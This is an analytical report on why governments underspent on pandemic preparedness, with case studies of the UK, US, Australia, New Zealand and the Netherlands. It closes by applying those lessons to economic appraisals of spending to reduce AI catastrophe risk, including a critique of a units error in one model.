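The two studies are compatible, because voters may well approve of preparedness spending but not reward it if they don't hear about it. The survey question included what the governor had spent, so respondents knew. Real voters see relief on television and in their bank accounts, but most never hear that a flood barrier or a laboratory received a grant. Healy and Malhotra found that larger preparedness projects won no more votes than small ones, but a project's size is a poor measure of its publicity, and they had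 no data on news coverage.

Politicians seem to interpret this silence as indifference. The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, a summary of research by Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor, reports that legislators typically think the public cares more about relief after a disaster than about preparing for one. In the same research, people who were told what their state spent on preparedness and relief thought it should spend about six times as much on both.

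The voter explanation accounts well for the American balance between relief and preparedness, but less well for the decline in state grants. The grants cost about $2 per American in 2020, so if few voters would notice an increase, few would resent paying for it. The explanation also cannot explain why governments that face no competitive elections were unprepared, as most countries were in 2017.

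### Waiting for other countries

Preparedness in one country also protects others, so governments may free ride on one another's spending. If this were the main cause of the shortfall, international funds would be the most underfunded, governments would still fund measures that mostly protect their own people, and large countries would do more than small ones because they keep more of the benefit.

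Governments can be expected to give too little to international pandemic programs when contributions are voluntary and every country benefits whether or not it pays. The cut in WHO's outbreak budget, the shortage of money at the ACT Accelerator and the small size of the Pandemic Fund are consistent with this.

The need for international cooperation does not explain low domestic spending. The American grants paid for planning, staff and laboratories inside the United States, yet they fell by half in real terms. Glennerster and colleagues' finding that the United States would gain $61 billion by building vaccine capacity for its own people is even harder to reconcile with this explanation, because the country would not need anyone else's cooperation to get that gain. Their model came out after COVID-19, so officials could not have used it in 2015, but they could have examined the same question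 then.

Free riding explains why the world underspent on measures such as disease surveillance in poor countries, but it doesn't explain much of why rich countries underspent on their own protection.

### Budget rules

Congress sets the preparedness grants one year at a time. A health department that can't count on next year's money will hesitate to hire an epidemiologist or sign a long lease on a laboratory. According to *Reexamining Health-Care Coalitions*, this uncertainty prevents long-term planning.

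Budget rules for emergencies further discouraged spending on preparedness. From 2012 to 2021 American law capped regular spending, but money that Congress designated as emergency spending did not count against the caps. More money for preparedness therefore had to come out of other programmes, unlike money for an outbreak already under way. Regular budgets stayed flat or shrank and emergency bills were large, as one would expect under such rules. Emergency money also tends to come late. Officials and outside experts told GAO that it was important for expanding capacity in a crisis, but that its timing could limit the response.

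Budget offices also count different things from economists. American agencies must weigh costs and benefits when they write major regulations, and they routinely put a value on lives saved. Congress has no such requirement when it decides how much to spend, and the official cost estimate of a bill covers its effect on federal spending and revenue but not the value of the lives it would save.

If the value of lives lost is excluded from the Council of Economic Advisers' 2019 estimates, the average cost of a pandemic in its scenarios is $137 billion, and the expected annual loss falls from $72 billion to $5.5 billion. Households and businesses would bear most of that annual loss. The federal government collects about a sixth of national output in tax and pays a share of medical bills, so its own expected loss would be perhaps $1 billion to $2 billion a year. The state and hospital grants together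 cost $950 million in 2020, so on a strict cash basis the government was already spending about as much as it could justify.

Officials may never have done that calculation, but it shows how someone could read the same report the economists read and see no reason to spend more.

Finance officials' calculation was wrong even in cash terms, because it left out what the government would spend to rescue the economy. The CARES Act of March 2020 alone cost $2 trillion. If a pandemic requiring such a law has a 1% chance of starting each year, the law's expected cost is $20 billion a year, many times the cost of the grants. Economists' pre-2020 estimates omitted rescue spending, the item that mattered most to finance officials, which is partly why those officials underestimated the cost of pandemics.

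Budget rules explain the American figures better than voters or free riding do, but rules differ between countries, and poor preparation was widespread. The British Treasury's appraisal guidance, for example, does put a value on lives. Legislators can also change a rule that blocks spending they want, as Congress did when it exempted emergencies from its own spending caps.

### Rare events and short terms of office

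Psychologists and legal scholars use "probability neglect" to mean the tendency to respond to how vivid a danger is and ignore how likely it is. It leads people to worry too much just after a disaster and too little at other times. The largest of the grants to American states came right after anthrax letters killed five people. SARS, Ebola and Zika later showed that new diseases could spread across borders, but few Americans died of them, and the grants kept shrinking.

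Evidence from opinion surveys is more mixed. Support for more spending on prevention fell by 6.6 points on a 100-point scale between 2021 and 2023, about twice the fall for relief, which suggests that attention fades. But most people still preferred prevention. Before mentioning prevention, Gilens and colleagues asked respondents what came to mind about disaster spending, and 30% raised prevention, nearly as many as the 33% who raised relief.

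Much spending that looks like panic can also be explained by immediate need. When Ebola reached the United States in 2014, hospitals needed training and equipment at once, and even a calm government would have paid for them.

Short terms of office give politicians a reason to delay spending on preparedness. With a 1% chance of starting each year, a pandemic as bad as COVID-19 has about a 4% chance of starting during a four-year term, so a leader who pays for preparedness will almost certainly leave office before anyone benefits. Imperial College London's *Economics of Pandemic Preparedness* (2024), a report on a workshop of economists and disease experts, gives this as one reason more urgent priorities come before preparedness.

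Healy and Malhotra found that voters do not reward even projects that a president starts and finishes within one term, which suggests that the delay is not the main obstacle. Smaller outbreaks also happen much more often than once a century. H1N1, Ebola and Zika all required emergency bills between 2009 and 2016, under a single president, so an administration that expected to serve two terms had a good chance of using what it built. Governments with the same short terms also pay for warships that take a decade to build. Defence has large industries and a permanent department to argue for it every year, which preparedness mostly lacks.

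### Doubt about what the money would buy

A careful and far-sighted budget official might have accepted that pandemics were very costly and still refused to pay for preparedness, because no one could show how much of the loss the spending would prevent.

A member of Congress could learn from the performance measures for the American grants that the money was paying for real activity, but nobody could use them to work out how many deaths another $100 million would prevent. GAO reviewed 20 measures of how well grant recipients were prepared for infectious disease, and most recipients met the target on 16 of them. The weakest area was epidemiology, where most met only one target of three. The measures cover matters such as whether laboratories send results electronically, and the recipients report their own performance.

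The Pandemic Fund's *Global Health Security and the Elusive Economic Lens*, written by the fund's advisory council, says finance officials still have no practical and widely trusted way to compare preparedness investments. The council includes drug companies and insurers that would gain from more spending, so the admission carries some weight. The Imperial workshop reached a similar view, and one of its exercises illustrated the problem. It asked three groups of experts how they would spend an imaginary £5 billion. The group on governance put £2 billion into general health care, £2 billion into reducing the social and economic effects of a pandemic, and £500 million each into stockpiles or insurance and into international surveillance. The group on vaccines wanted local manufacturing. Their assigned topics explain some of the difference, but a finance minister could not have used these two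 answers to decide what to fund first.

Estimates of total losses had little influence on budgets, which is consistent with governments doubting that the proposed programmes would work. The World Bank's 2012 report and the 2016 Commission's report had years to affect budgets, but the American state grants rose by less than 4% between 2016 and 2020, less than inflation. Neither report could estimate with any confidence what share of pandemics its programme would stop.

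But governments did not act as if they were waiting for evidence of effectiveness. Congress funded the state grants most generously in 2002, when they were new and had no track record. In March 2020 it approved tens of billions of dollars within weeks, with no appraisal of the returns. An emergency justifies some haste, but a government with serious doubts could have spent a little in quiet years to find out what worked, for instance by testing different approaches in different states. Most likely, the doubt was reasonable but also gave officials a respectable excuse not to act, and few of them had a reason to resolve it.

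### The White House report that changed little

The Council of Economic Advisers published its estimate in September 2019, about three months before the first known cases of COVID-19. Because of that timing, this can look like the clearest case of a government that knew the danger and did nothing.

The report's timing makes it a poor test of whether economic estimates influence spending. The White House had already sent Congress its budget for 2020, so new money would normally have had to wait for the 2021 budget, which took effect in October 2020. The task force's plan for faster vaccines was not due until January, and new factories would have taken years. Even if everyone in government had accepted the report the day it appeared, the country would have had almost the same equipment when the pandemic began.

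In February 2020 the White House proposed a budget for 2021 that, according to Farberman and colleagues, would have cut funding for some programmes. The economists who had put the expected loss at $72 billion a year worked for the same president, but a separate office draws up the budget, and it had no obligation to use their figure. So some officials had calculated the value of preparedness, while others were working to spending limits that did not take it into account.

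The report probably had so little effect partly because it didn't estimate the cost of faster vaccine production. Until agencies had worked out that cost, the White House had no sum to ask Congress to approve. Free riding can't be the reason, because the report counted only benefits to Americans. Doubt about effectiveness probably mattered less than the missing estimate, and it explains less here than elsewhere because the value of an earlier vaccine is easier to model than the value of better surveillance.

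## What national reviews concluded after COVID-19

After COVID-19, official reviewers in Britain, Australia, New Zealand and the Netherlands criticised how their countries had prepared, and the White House drew up a plan to transform American pandemic defences. They mostly recommended capacities such as stockpiles, data systems and new agencies, and rarely tried to estimate their value. None of the five governments appears to have published a full cost-benefit analysis of its preparedness programme by October 2026. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry came closest by recommending that ministers publish one.

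### Britain's two worst cases

In 2019, many people in Britain and abroad thought the country was one of the best prepared in the world for a pandemic. The Cabinet Office, which coordinates emergency planning, grouped risks and described each group with a reasonable worst-case scenario. This is a severe but plausible event for departments to plan for, not a prediction. *Module 1 report* (Hallett, 2024), the first report of the Inquiry that Hallett chairs, examined the two scenarios that officials used for infectious diseases.

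| Year of assessment | Influenza pandemic: deaths | Influenza pandemic: other casualties | Other new disease: deaths | Other new disease: other casualties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 750,000 | Half the population | 200 | 2,000 |
| 2016 | 750,000 | 30 million | 101 to 1,000 | 2,000 to 10,000 |
| 2019 | 820,000 | 32.8 million | 200 | 2,000 |

Hallett concluded that Britain had prepared for the wrong pandemic. Officials had planned for an enormous influenza pandemic and for a small outbreak of a disease like SARS, and COVID-19 fell between the two. SARS and MERS, another coronavirus disease, had shown that a coronavirus pandemic was possible, and she called the lack of a scenario for one a "fundamental error". She accepts that influenza was and still is the greatest pandemic risk. Experts in other Western countries thought so too, and the economists who estimated pandemic losses before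 2020 modelled little else.

Officials also made opposite assumptions about the response in the two scenarios. They left countermeasures out of the influenza scenario because they thought the effects too hard to predict. In the 2019 scenario for other new diseases, they assumed that basic contact tracing would control the outbreak. In an economic appraisal, this is equivalent to setting the share of the loss averted at zero for influenza and near 100% for the other diseases. Officials never considered how much large-scale testing and tracing could do against a disease that spread widely, so they had no reason to pay for it.

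Matt Hancock, the health secretary when COVID-19 arrived, told the Inquiry that this was a failure of "doctrine". Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer, agreed only in part, because a government also needs a plan for when its attempts to stop a disease fail. Both can be right, since a government with a plan for handling deaths still needs one for reducing them.

Britain did not underestimate how deadly a pandemic could be. The 2019 scenario assumed that about 1.25% of the population would die, nearly twice the American death rate in 1918. A briefing for Hancock when he took office in 2018 gave a 3% yearly chance of an influenza pandemic, based on the three in the twentieth century, and a worst-case toll of 750,000 deaths.

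Multiplying those two figures overstates the expected annual loss, because the 3% is the chance of any influenza pandemic, and most would be far milder than the worst case of 750,000 deaths. The result is 22,500 deaths a year, enough to justify spending tens of billions of pounds a year on prevention. On the American curve that Fan and colleagues fitted, a pandemic that kills 750,000 people in a country of Britain's size would be expected about once every 5,300 years. Their average for rich countries would mean roughly 1,300 British deaths a year, a seventeenth of the 22,500. A minister who read the briefing would have known that pandemics were the government's highest risk, but not how much reducing that risk was worth.

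### How much weight to give likelihood

Hallett wants officials to write several scenarios for each risk and to give less weight to likelihood. The Royal Academy of Engineering had given the government similar advice in 2021, arguing that officials can rarely estimate likelihood with much confidence. Oliver Letwin, a former minister responsible for resilience, said that even a very unlikely event would be disastrous if it happened.

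This is good advice for deciding which scenarios to study but poor advice for setting budgets. A government can't afford full protection against every terrible event, and a 3% yearly chance of a given loss justifies thirty times as much spending as a 0.1% chance. The cost-benefit analysis that Hallett recommends elsewhere in the report would also need at least rough probabilities.

Katharine Hammond, who ran the Cabinet Office's emergency planning unit, told the Inquiry that the unit lacked the capacity to develop multiple pandemic scenarios. That may well be true, and it suggests the unit should have been larger, because even a dozen more analysts would have cost almost nothing compared with the losses at stake.

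The risk assessments also left out the harm that the response itself might do. In April 2022 a new government board noted that British output had fallen by 25% between February and April 2020, partly because of lockdown, and that no one had assessed the risks of such measures in advance. Economists had made much the same omission in their loss estimates. The Treasury knew how the process worked, because it helped design the method for assessing economic impacts and sat on the group that was supposed to challenge the results.

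From 2008 to 2019, the risk assessments repeatedly claimed that the health department had a national plan for dealing with SARS. The Inquiry asked the government for the plan, did not receive it, and was not satisfied that it had ever existed.

### What the Inquiry said about money

Hallett wrote that money spent on preparedness "will be vastly outweighed by the cost of not doing so". Her evidence is the enormous cost of COVID-19. This compares the spending with the whole cost of the pandemic, although she claims only that better preparation might have avoided some of it. Her conclusion is probably correct for many kinds of spending, but she gives no way to tell which.

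A public inquiry is poorly suited to that task because its role is to take sworn evidence, compel witnesses to appear and establish who was responsible for what. Hallett also thought elected politicians should decide how much to spend. She contrasted her inquiry with the commissions in Sweden, Norway, Denmark and Australia, which were led by experts in fields such as public health and economics. In her view, such commissions can be quicker and cheaper but lack the legal powers and public scrutiny of a statutory inquiry.

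Her eighth recommendation was that each of the four governments in the United Kingdom should report to its legislature at least every three years on the risks of major emergencies, including a cost-benefit analysis of accepting each risk compared with acting to reduce it. This was arguably the most useful recommendation for a finance ministry, because it would make ministers publicly responsible for the risks they chose not to reduce.

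In its reply, the UK Government (2025) agreed that transparency was important and promised to keep its annual statement to Parliament on risk and resilience, but did not mention the cost-benefit analysis. It kept the reasonable worst-case scenario as the benchmark for general response capabilities, though it said departments must consider several scenarios when they assess a risk. One severe scenario is a reasonable guide to how many hospital beds or trained staff a country might need in any emergency, but a bad guide to capabilities that depend on the disease, such as testing.

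The UK Government promised to trial, by 2026, a form of risk assessment based on how prepared the country is rather than how likely each event is. The trial could show where the gaps are, but it would not show which are worth closing. The National Audit Office, which audits public spending for Parliament, had said in 2021 that the government needed to define how much risk from such events it was willing to take before it could prepare properly.

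Markson (2025) reported in *Ministers sidestep ‘most important’ recommendation from first Covid Inquiry report* that ministers also declined to create the independent statutory body that Hallett considered her most important recommendation. The body would have advised on which capabilities the country needed. Without it, the departments that would have to pay for preparedness also judge whether they are prepared enough.

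The Inquiry's second report, published in November 2025, covered decisions made during the pandemic. *Covid Inquiry* (Dunton, 2025) says the report found that the failure to act sooner could have led to more than 20,000 deaths. That is a hundred times the death toll in the 2019 scenario for a new disease other than influenza. At the world average value of $1.3 million per death, those lives would be worth $26 billion. Better data might have saved some of them, but ministers had plenty of warning by March 2020, so it would be wrong to credit the whole sum to preparedness spending.

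### Britain's budget

The UK government announced £460 million for pandemic preparedness and health protection in its autumn 2024 budget. In March 2026 it published a pandemic strategy running to 2030, which it said was backed by about £1 billion of investment over the current spending review period. According to Pulse Today, a magazine for family doctors, that period runs to 2028–29 for day-to-day spending and to 2029–30 for capital. The investment therefore comes to roughly £250 million to £330 million a year, or £4 to £5 per person.

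The £1 billion is for health protection as a whole, so some of it would be useful even if no pandemic came. According to the UK Government's *£1 billion invested in health protection as new Pandemic Strategy published*, it covers access to vaccines and treatments, better surveillance and the ability to expand testing to the whole population. The health department is also moving to "dynamic" stockpiling of protective equipment, in which hospitals use the stock in their ordinary work and the department replaces it, so less of it expires in a warehouse. This lowers the cost of preparedness without requiring an estimate of how likely a pandemic is.

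A further £250 million over the current Parliament will go towards a biosecurity centre at Harlow in Essex, which the UK Government expects to be fully operational by 2038. If the old estimate of 3% a year is right, an influenza pandemic has about a 30% chance of starting before then.

It is too early to say how well the new system works. Officials tested it in a national exercise called Pegasus, but the government does not plan to publish the full results until winter 2026, according to ADPH's *Pandemic Preparedness strategy published* (2026). Funding after the current period depends on future spending reviews. FPH, the professional body for public health specialists, welcomed the commitment but warned that British preparedness "repeatedly erodes between crises".

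### The American plan of 2021

The United States produced the largest national costing, *American Pandemic Preparedness*, which the White House published in September 2021. It came out of a review of biological preparedness that President Biden ordered on his first day in office. The plan would cost $65.3 billion over seven to ten years and prepare the country for viruses of any family, according to News Photos Features' coverage of the White House press call.

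Part of the costing shows how the White House built up the total. DCAT Value Chain Insights' *Biden Administration Outlines $65.3-Bn Pandemic Preparedness Plan* lists $8.8 billion for what the plan calls core capabilities:

- $3.1 billion for better protective equipment
- $2.1 billion for stockpiles and for supply chains for drug ingredients
- $2.0 billion for laboratory safety and for deterring biological attacks
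- $1.6 billion for the regulators who approve vaccines, treatments and tests

These figures are the costs of meeting a list of needs, like the G20 panel's figures. The White House (2021) said it was "hard to imagine a higher return on national investment", on the grounds that prevention costs far less than a pandemic.

Two years before the plan, the White House's Council of Economic Advisers had estimated the expected loss from influenza pandemics at about $72 billion a year. The White House could have used this estimate to appraise the plan, which would cost $6.5 billion to $9.3 billion a year and so would break even if it averted 9% to 13% of that loss. A programme that includes faster vaccines could plausibly do this, though this is not obvious. A table showing what each part of the plan would contribute would have given Congress specific estimates to debate.

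Congress was less willing to spend than the plan required. NY1 (2021) reported that seven senators had asked congressional leaders in July 2021 for at least $30 billion. The White House asked for at least $15 billion to start, less than a quarter of the plan's full cost, according to ASCP's *Biden Administration Seeking $65B For Future Pandemic Preparedness* (2021). The president's 2023 budget requested $88.2 billion over five years, which Congress did not provide.

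Some useful work went ahead anyway. In September 2021 the White House allocated $2.7 billion to expand American production of vaccine-making materials, and a year later its *Fact Sheet* (2022) reported progress on several of the plan's capabilities. This fell far short of the transformation the White House had costed, even though it made its request while Americans were still dying of COVID-19.

The government has since reversed part of the progress on vaccines. In August 2025 the health department announced that it was winding down 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth almost $500 million. The cut weakened research on the type of vaccine that factories can adapt fastest to a new disease. A government could reasonably prefer another technology, but its case would have to include the cost of getting a vaccine later.

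### Australia and New Zealand

Australia's inquiry produced one of the few monetary estimates in these reviews. It found that delays in buying and distributing COVID-19 vaccines cost the economy A$31 billion (Jackson, 2024). The government committed A$252 million to a permanent Centre for Disease Control, one of the inquiry's central recommendations, on the day the inquiry reported in October 2024.

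The ratio of the two figures, more than 120 to 1, is a badly misleading measure of the centre's return. The A$31 billion is the cost of a mistake in a pandemic that had already happened, and a new agency might not have prevented it. A fairer calculation assumes a 1% yearly chance of a similar pandemic, which makes the expected cost of a similar delay A$310 million a year. If the A$252 million covers four years, as Australian budget measures usually do, the centre costs A$63 million a year. It would have to prevent about a fifth of the expected cost of delay to pay for itself through shorter delays alone.

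Australia's COVID-19 inquiry made nine broad recommendations and listed 26 actions, 19 of them for the following 12 to 18 months (Basseal and Marais, 2024, *Australia's COVID inquiry shows why a permanent 'centre for disease control'*). Health minister Mark Butler called the plans that existed in 2020 "grossly inadequate", according to AAP's *Nation's sick state of readiness for pandemics unmasked* (2024). AAP also reported that Australia was less prepared in 2024 than in 2020, because COVID-19 had exhausted its health services, civil service and economy.

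Australia closed its borders early, several states imposed lockdowns lasting months, and the country had one of the lowest rates of excess deaths in the world. But the public had also become less patient with restrictions, and the inquiry doubted that people would cooperate to the same extent again. If they cooperate less in the next pandemic, a vaccine will have to arrive sooner to do as much good.

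The new centre had existed in interim form since the start of 2024. The government planned to have it fully operating from 1 January 2026, according to PHAA's *COVID-19 Response Inquiry*.

New Zealand's Royal Commission on COVID-19 Lessons Learned had two phases. The first made 39 recommendations in 2024, and the second, with new commissioners, made another 24 in March 2026. The second phase covered government decisions from February 2021 to October 2022, including those on vaccines. In *Whītiki Aotearoa* (2026), the commission called for more investment in data and modelling, so that officials could analyse important decisions and their effects in more detail. It also called for clearer powers and stronger safeguards for rights in pandemic law. According to the Science Media Centre's *Covid inquiry phase two*, the recommendations included improving economic modelling and designing financial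 assistance before the next crisis.

Better modelling would help governments judge when the costs of a lockdown exceed its benefits. The same models could estimate the value of pandemic preparedness, because both questions depend on how many infections a measure prevents and how it affects the economy. New Zealand would be a good place to try this because it kept infections low for longer than most countries, and so has unusual evidence on the benefits and costs of doing so.

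*Government response to Covid19 investigation* (Lynch, 2026) reported that the government accepted all 63 recommendations in some form in July 2026: 21 in full, 36 in principle and six in part. Accepting a recommendation in principle does not commit the government to funding it. When the first phase's findings were published, PHCC, a group of New Zealand public health researchers, warned that the government was making major staff cuts in the areas that respond to epidemics and urged it to freeze the cuts.

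### The Dutch programme and its cancellation

The Netherlands is the clearest example of a government funding preparedness and then changing its mind. In November 2022 the cabinet allocated €670 million through 2026 because the health ministry thought the country's approach to COVID-19 had not been good enough. NL Times' *Cabinet allocates €670 million to improve pandemic preparation in the future* (2022) reported that €74 million over two years would go to regional health services, partly to train staff, and €48 million over three years to data and computer systems. The Government of the Netherlands described the policy as a €300 million a year increase in the public health budget, which is about €17 per person.

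The next coalition decided to remove all of this funding. Health minister Fleur Agema set out the cut in an October 2024 letter to parliament, the Ministerie van Volksgezondheid, Welzijn en Sport's *Infectieziektenbestrijding* (2024). The cut would rise to a permanent €300 million a year and fall entirely on the preparedness programme. Agema conceded that the cuts were "undesirable" and promised to look for other money, according to NL Times' *Health minister Agema promises to invest money in pandemic preparation*.

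The Dutch ministry later restored part of the funding that had been cut. NL Times' *Netherlands woefully underprepared for a new pandemic, health services say* reported that the regional health services called the restoration partial and temporary. The first cut affected, for example, 75 full-time posts for pandemic preparedness coordinators, according to a document published by the Eerste Kamer, the upper house of parliament.

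The Dutch Safety Board, an independent body that investigates disasters, found that the Netherlands was still not sufficiently prepared for a pandemic. In February 2026 its chairman, Chris van Dam, said he was very concerned because another new government was scrapping the plans and budget for pandemic preparedness, according to NL Times' *Dutch Safety Board very concerned by new government cutting pandemic preparedness budget* (2026).

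The coalition needed savings, and the €300 million would appear in its budget every year, whereas the extra expected loss would not appear in any budget. Free riding does not explain this decision well, because much of the money was for the country's own health services. Ignorance does not explain it well either, since the responsible minister openly called the cut a bad idea.

### Whether any government valued preparedness

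| Country | Main criticism or concern | What the reviewers or planners wanted | Money value given | What the government did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Planning for the wrong pandemic and no attention to prevention | Several scenarios, an independent body and a published cost-benefit analysis | None, beyond the claim that inaction costs far more | About £1 billion for health protection; no independent body |
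| United States | Too little investment in public health, research and supply chains, according to senators | A $65.3 billion programme | A costing, with no estimate of the loss averted | Congress did not fund the full programme; the health department cut mRNA research in 2025 |
| Australia | Inadequate plans and slow vaccination | 26 actions, including a Centre for Disease Control | A$31 billion for the cost of vaccine delays | A$252 million for the centre |
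| New Zealand | Weak modelling and unclear legal powers | 63 recommendations over two phases | Called for better economic modelling | Accepted 21 recommendations in full and 42 in principle or in part |
| Netherlands | Insufficient preparedness | A permanent programme of €300 million a year | A budget | Funded the programme, then cut it |

A rough analysis would not have been hard to produce. Based on Fan and colleagues' figures, the expected cost of influenza deaths in rich countries is about 0.32% of national income a year. The expected losses below apply that rate to national incomes of £3 trillion for Britain, €1.1 trillion for the Netherlands and A$2.7 trillion for Australia. The American figure is from the Council of Economic Advisers.

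| Programme | Cost a year | Expected loss a year | Share of the loss it must avert |
|---|---|---|---|
| British health protection money | £250–330 million | £9.6 billion | About 3% |
| American plan of 2021 | $6.5–9.3 billion | $72 billion | 9% to 13% |
| Australian Centre for Disease Control | A$63 million | A$8.6 billion | Under 1% |
| Dutch preparedness programme | €300 million | €3.5 billion | About 9% |

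A critic might give each death a third of the weight because of the victims' ages, which would roughly triple these thresholds. The British and Australian programmes would still look worthwhile even if they did only a modest amount of good. The Dutch programme would have to avert about a quarter of the loss, and the American one between a quarter and two fifths, so a finance ministry could reasonably ask for evidence that they could.

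The thresholds in Britain and Australia are low partly because those governments are spending so little. They don't show that these programmes are better value than the larger Dutch one, which may avert more of the loss. Comparing the programmes would require an estimate of the share of the loss each would avert, and none of the reviews made one. The Dutch coalition therefore cut €300 million a year without a published estimate of how much the spending would benefit the country, and its predecessor had not published one either.

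## What the pandemic record suggests about appraising AI catastrophe risk

Economists have begun to estimate how much it is worth paying to reduce the risk of a catastrophe from artificial intelligence. As of October 2026, no government appears to have published such an estimate. The pandemic record is a useful guide to the mistakes these appraisals are likely to contain, especially comparing spending with the whole loss instead of the part that the spending would avert. It is much less useful for estimating the size of the risk, because there are no past AI catastrophes to count.

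### Jones's comparison with COVID-19

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, notes that the United States lost nearly 4% of GDP during the pandemic as people cut back their activity in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%. Many experts think the chance that AI kills everyone in the next decade is at least that high, so a similar sacrifice might be worthwhile.

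The comparison is loose, as Jones acknowledges. The 0.3% is roughly the share of Americans who died despite the 4% sacrifice, but the benefit of that sacrifice was the deaths it prevented. Americans also made the sacrifice after the virus had arrived. Before the pandemic, the main federal preparedness grants came to less than 0.005% of GDP. COVID-19 therefore shows what people will give up in an emergency, which is a poor guide to what they will spend to prevent one.

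Jones's argument from the value of a statistical life (VSL) is stronger. At $10 million per life, a typical figure for American agencies, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per head. Spread over 10 to 20 years, that would justify spending about 5% to 10% of income a year if the spending could remove the whole risk.

To allow for spending that removes only part of the risk, Jones models people who live through one period, ten years in the baseline, and then face a single chance of extinction. Spending during the period lowers that chance but leaves them less to consume. They should keep spending until another dollar of safety is worth no more than a dollar of consumption, which gives:

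share of income spent ÷ share consumed = elasticity × risk × value of life

The elasticity is the percentage fall in risk when spending rises by 1%. For a rough lower bound, Jones uses an elasticity of 0.01 and a risk of 1%, and values a life at 180 times a year's consumption. Multiplying the three numbers gives 1.8% of GDP a year.

The full model also needs a curve that links spending to risk, which can be written as:

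risk = (1 − φ)δ + φδ(1 − ξ)^G

Here δ is the risk with no spending, φ is the share of that risk that spending could at most remove, and G is total spending, measured in years of GDP. The parameter ξ is the share of the removable risk that spending one year's GDP would eliminate. Jones sets δ at 1% and both φ and ξ at one half. No one has measured φ or ξ, so he tries a wide range of values.

| Assumptions | Best spending, % of GDP a year | Risk that remains |
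|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8 | 0.67% |
| Initial risk of 0.5% | 8.3 | 0.39% |
| Initial risk of 2% | 23.2 | 1.20% |
| Money can remove only 20% of the risk | 5.9 | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes only 20% of the removable risk | 7.2 | 0.93% |
| Catastrophe 20 years away | 10.2 | 0.62% |
| Some value placed on future generations | 29.5 | 0.56% |

Jones also ran 10 million simulations with randomly drawn inputs. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP a year and was at least 1% in 65% of the runs. In a third of the runs, the best level was zero because the risk was very small or spending did little to reduce it.

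### An error in the units

The baseline result can't be right given Jones's own inputs. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years comes to about $134,000 per person, and in the model it lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. At $10 million per life, that reduction is worth about $33,000, and even eliminating the risk entirely would be worth only $100,000.

The likely cause is that the model mixes years with ten-year periods. It measures spending as a share of ten years' income but the value of a life in single years of consumption, which makes a life ten times too valuable relative to the spending. With both in the same units, the first dollar spent in the baseline returns about 42 cents, so the best amount to spend is zero. The best amount also falls to zero in the table's other rows, except the last, where it falls to about 5%. In the simulations, zero would be best in roughly five out of six runs.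 The rough lower bound drops from 1.8% of GDP to 0.18%, which is still about $50 billion a year for the United States.

The error matters because people quote the result. In the abstract of the published book chapter, Jones still concludes that spending at least 1% of GDP a year can be justified in most of the cases he considers.

That conclusion could still be true for other reasons. With the units corrected, the calculation gives 15.8% of GDP for a 10% risk and 8.3% for a 5% risk. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. Anyone who accepts those estimates can keep roughly his headline figures.

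The baseline also assumes that spending reduces risk very little, since removing half of the removable risk takes a full year of US economic output. At a 1% risk, the first dollars would cover their cost if they were 2.4 times as effective as the baseline assumes. A government that has spent almost nothing so far may well find projects that effective, but the model provides no evidence that it would.

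Growiec and Prettner (2025) estimate in *The Economics of p(doom)* that, even at the lowest risk estimates among AI experts, society would give up at least 10% of its consumption every year to be certain that AI turned out well. They conclude that underinvestment in AI safety is "colossal". But the 10% is the most that society would pay for certainty, like Martin and Pindyck's figures for eliminating pandemics, and no safety programme can offer certainty. Whether governments are spending too little depends on what the available programmes would achieve.

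### An appraisal under ordinary government rules

Some advocates of reducing extinction risk rely on longtermism, the view that the long-term future should weigh heavily in today's decisions. They argue that extinction would be bad mainly because it would prevent an enormous number of future lives. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley think democratic governments can't base policy on that argument, because it would justify extreme sacrifices for tiny reductions in risk, which voters would not accept. Shulman and Thornley try to show that standard cost-benefit analysis supports much more spending on preventing catastrophes, even if it counts only American lives.

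Shulman and Thornley define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. They take their probabilities mainly from the philosopher Toby Ord, who estimates a 10% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI over the next century, a 3% chance of one from an engineered pandemic and a 5% chance of a full-scale nuclear war. Together these give a 17% chance of at least one of these events per century, or 1.85% per decade if the risk is constant.

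They then consider a package of measures against all three dangers that would cost less than $400 billion over ten years and cut the risk by at least 0.1 percentage points. A catastrophe would kill at least five ninths of the world's population, so the package would save about 181,500 American lives on average. At $7 million each, the lowest value the US Department of Transportation uses, they are worth $1.27 trillion. Shulman and Thornley assume that governments pay all the costs at the start and that the benefits arrive only after ten years. Discounting at 7% a year gives:

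$1.27 trillion ÷ 1.07¹⁰ = $646 billion

The benefit is 1.6 times the cost, and about 80% of it goes to Americans who are already alive. Shulman and Thornley think a cut in risk of 0.5 percentage points is more realistic. With that cut, a VSL of $11.8 million and a 3% discount rate, the benefit is over 20 times the cost.

The figure of 0.1 percentage points comes from a thought experiment in which Shulman and Thornley imagine many worlds that fit the present evidence and judge that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in 1,000 of them. They call this a low bar, but it would mean removing about 5% of the total risk, and their preferred figure would mean removing 27%. They list sensible measures without estimating what each would achieve, much as the G20 panel did for pandemics.

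Their result also provides little information about AI, because roughly $300 billion of the approximately $320 billion in spending they itemise is for pandemics and at most $10 billion is for AI safety and governance. They argue in a footnote that the pandemic measures would be worthwhile even if they only made pandemics like COVID-19 a fifth less likely. The AI spending has to be justified separately, which is easy on their cautious assumptions, since the $10 billion would pay for itself if it lowered the chance of a catastrophe by about one in 65,000.

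Jones, like Shulman and Thornley, concludes that governments should spend far more, but their estimates of how much spending reduces the risk differ enormously. Shulman and Thornley's $400 billion package is about 1.4% of one year's American GDP. On Jones's baseline curve, that much spending cuts the risk by only 0.005 percentage points, a twentieth of Shulman and Thornley's lower figure and a hundredth of their preferred one. The comparison is rough because their package covers three dangers and Jones considers only AI. Still, as with pandemics, the result depends most on the estimate with the least evidence, which here is how much the spending reduces the risk.

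### What governments have appraised

Phillips-Robins (2022), in *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis*, reported that no public US regulatory analysis had tried to value pandemic mitigation, bioterrorism prevention or the regulation of hostile AI. The Supreme Court has allowed agencies to treat small, uncertain risks of disaster as zero in some circumstances.

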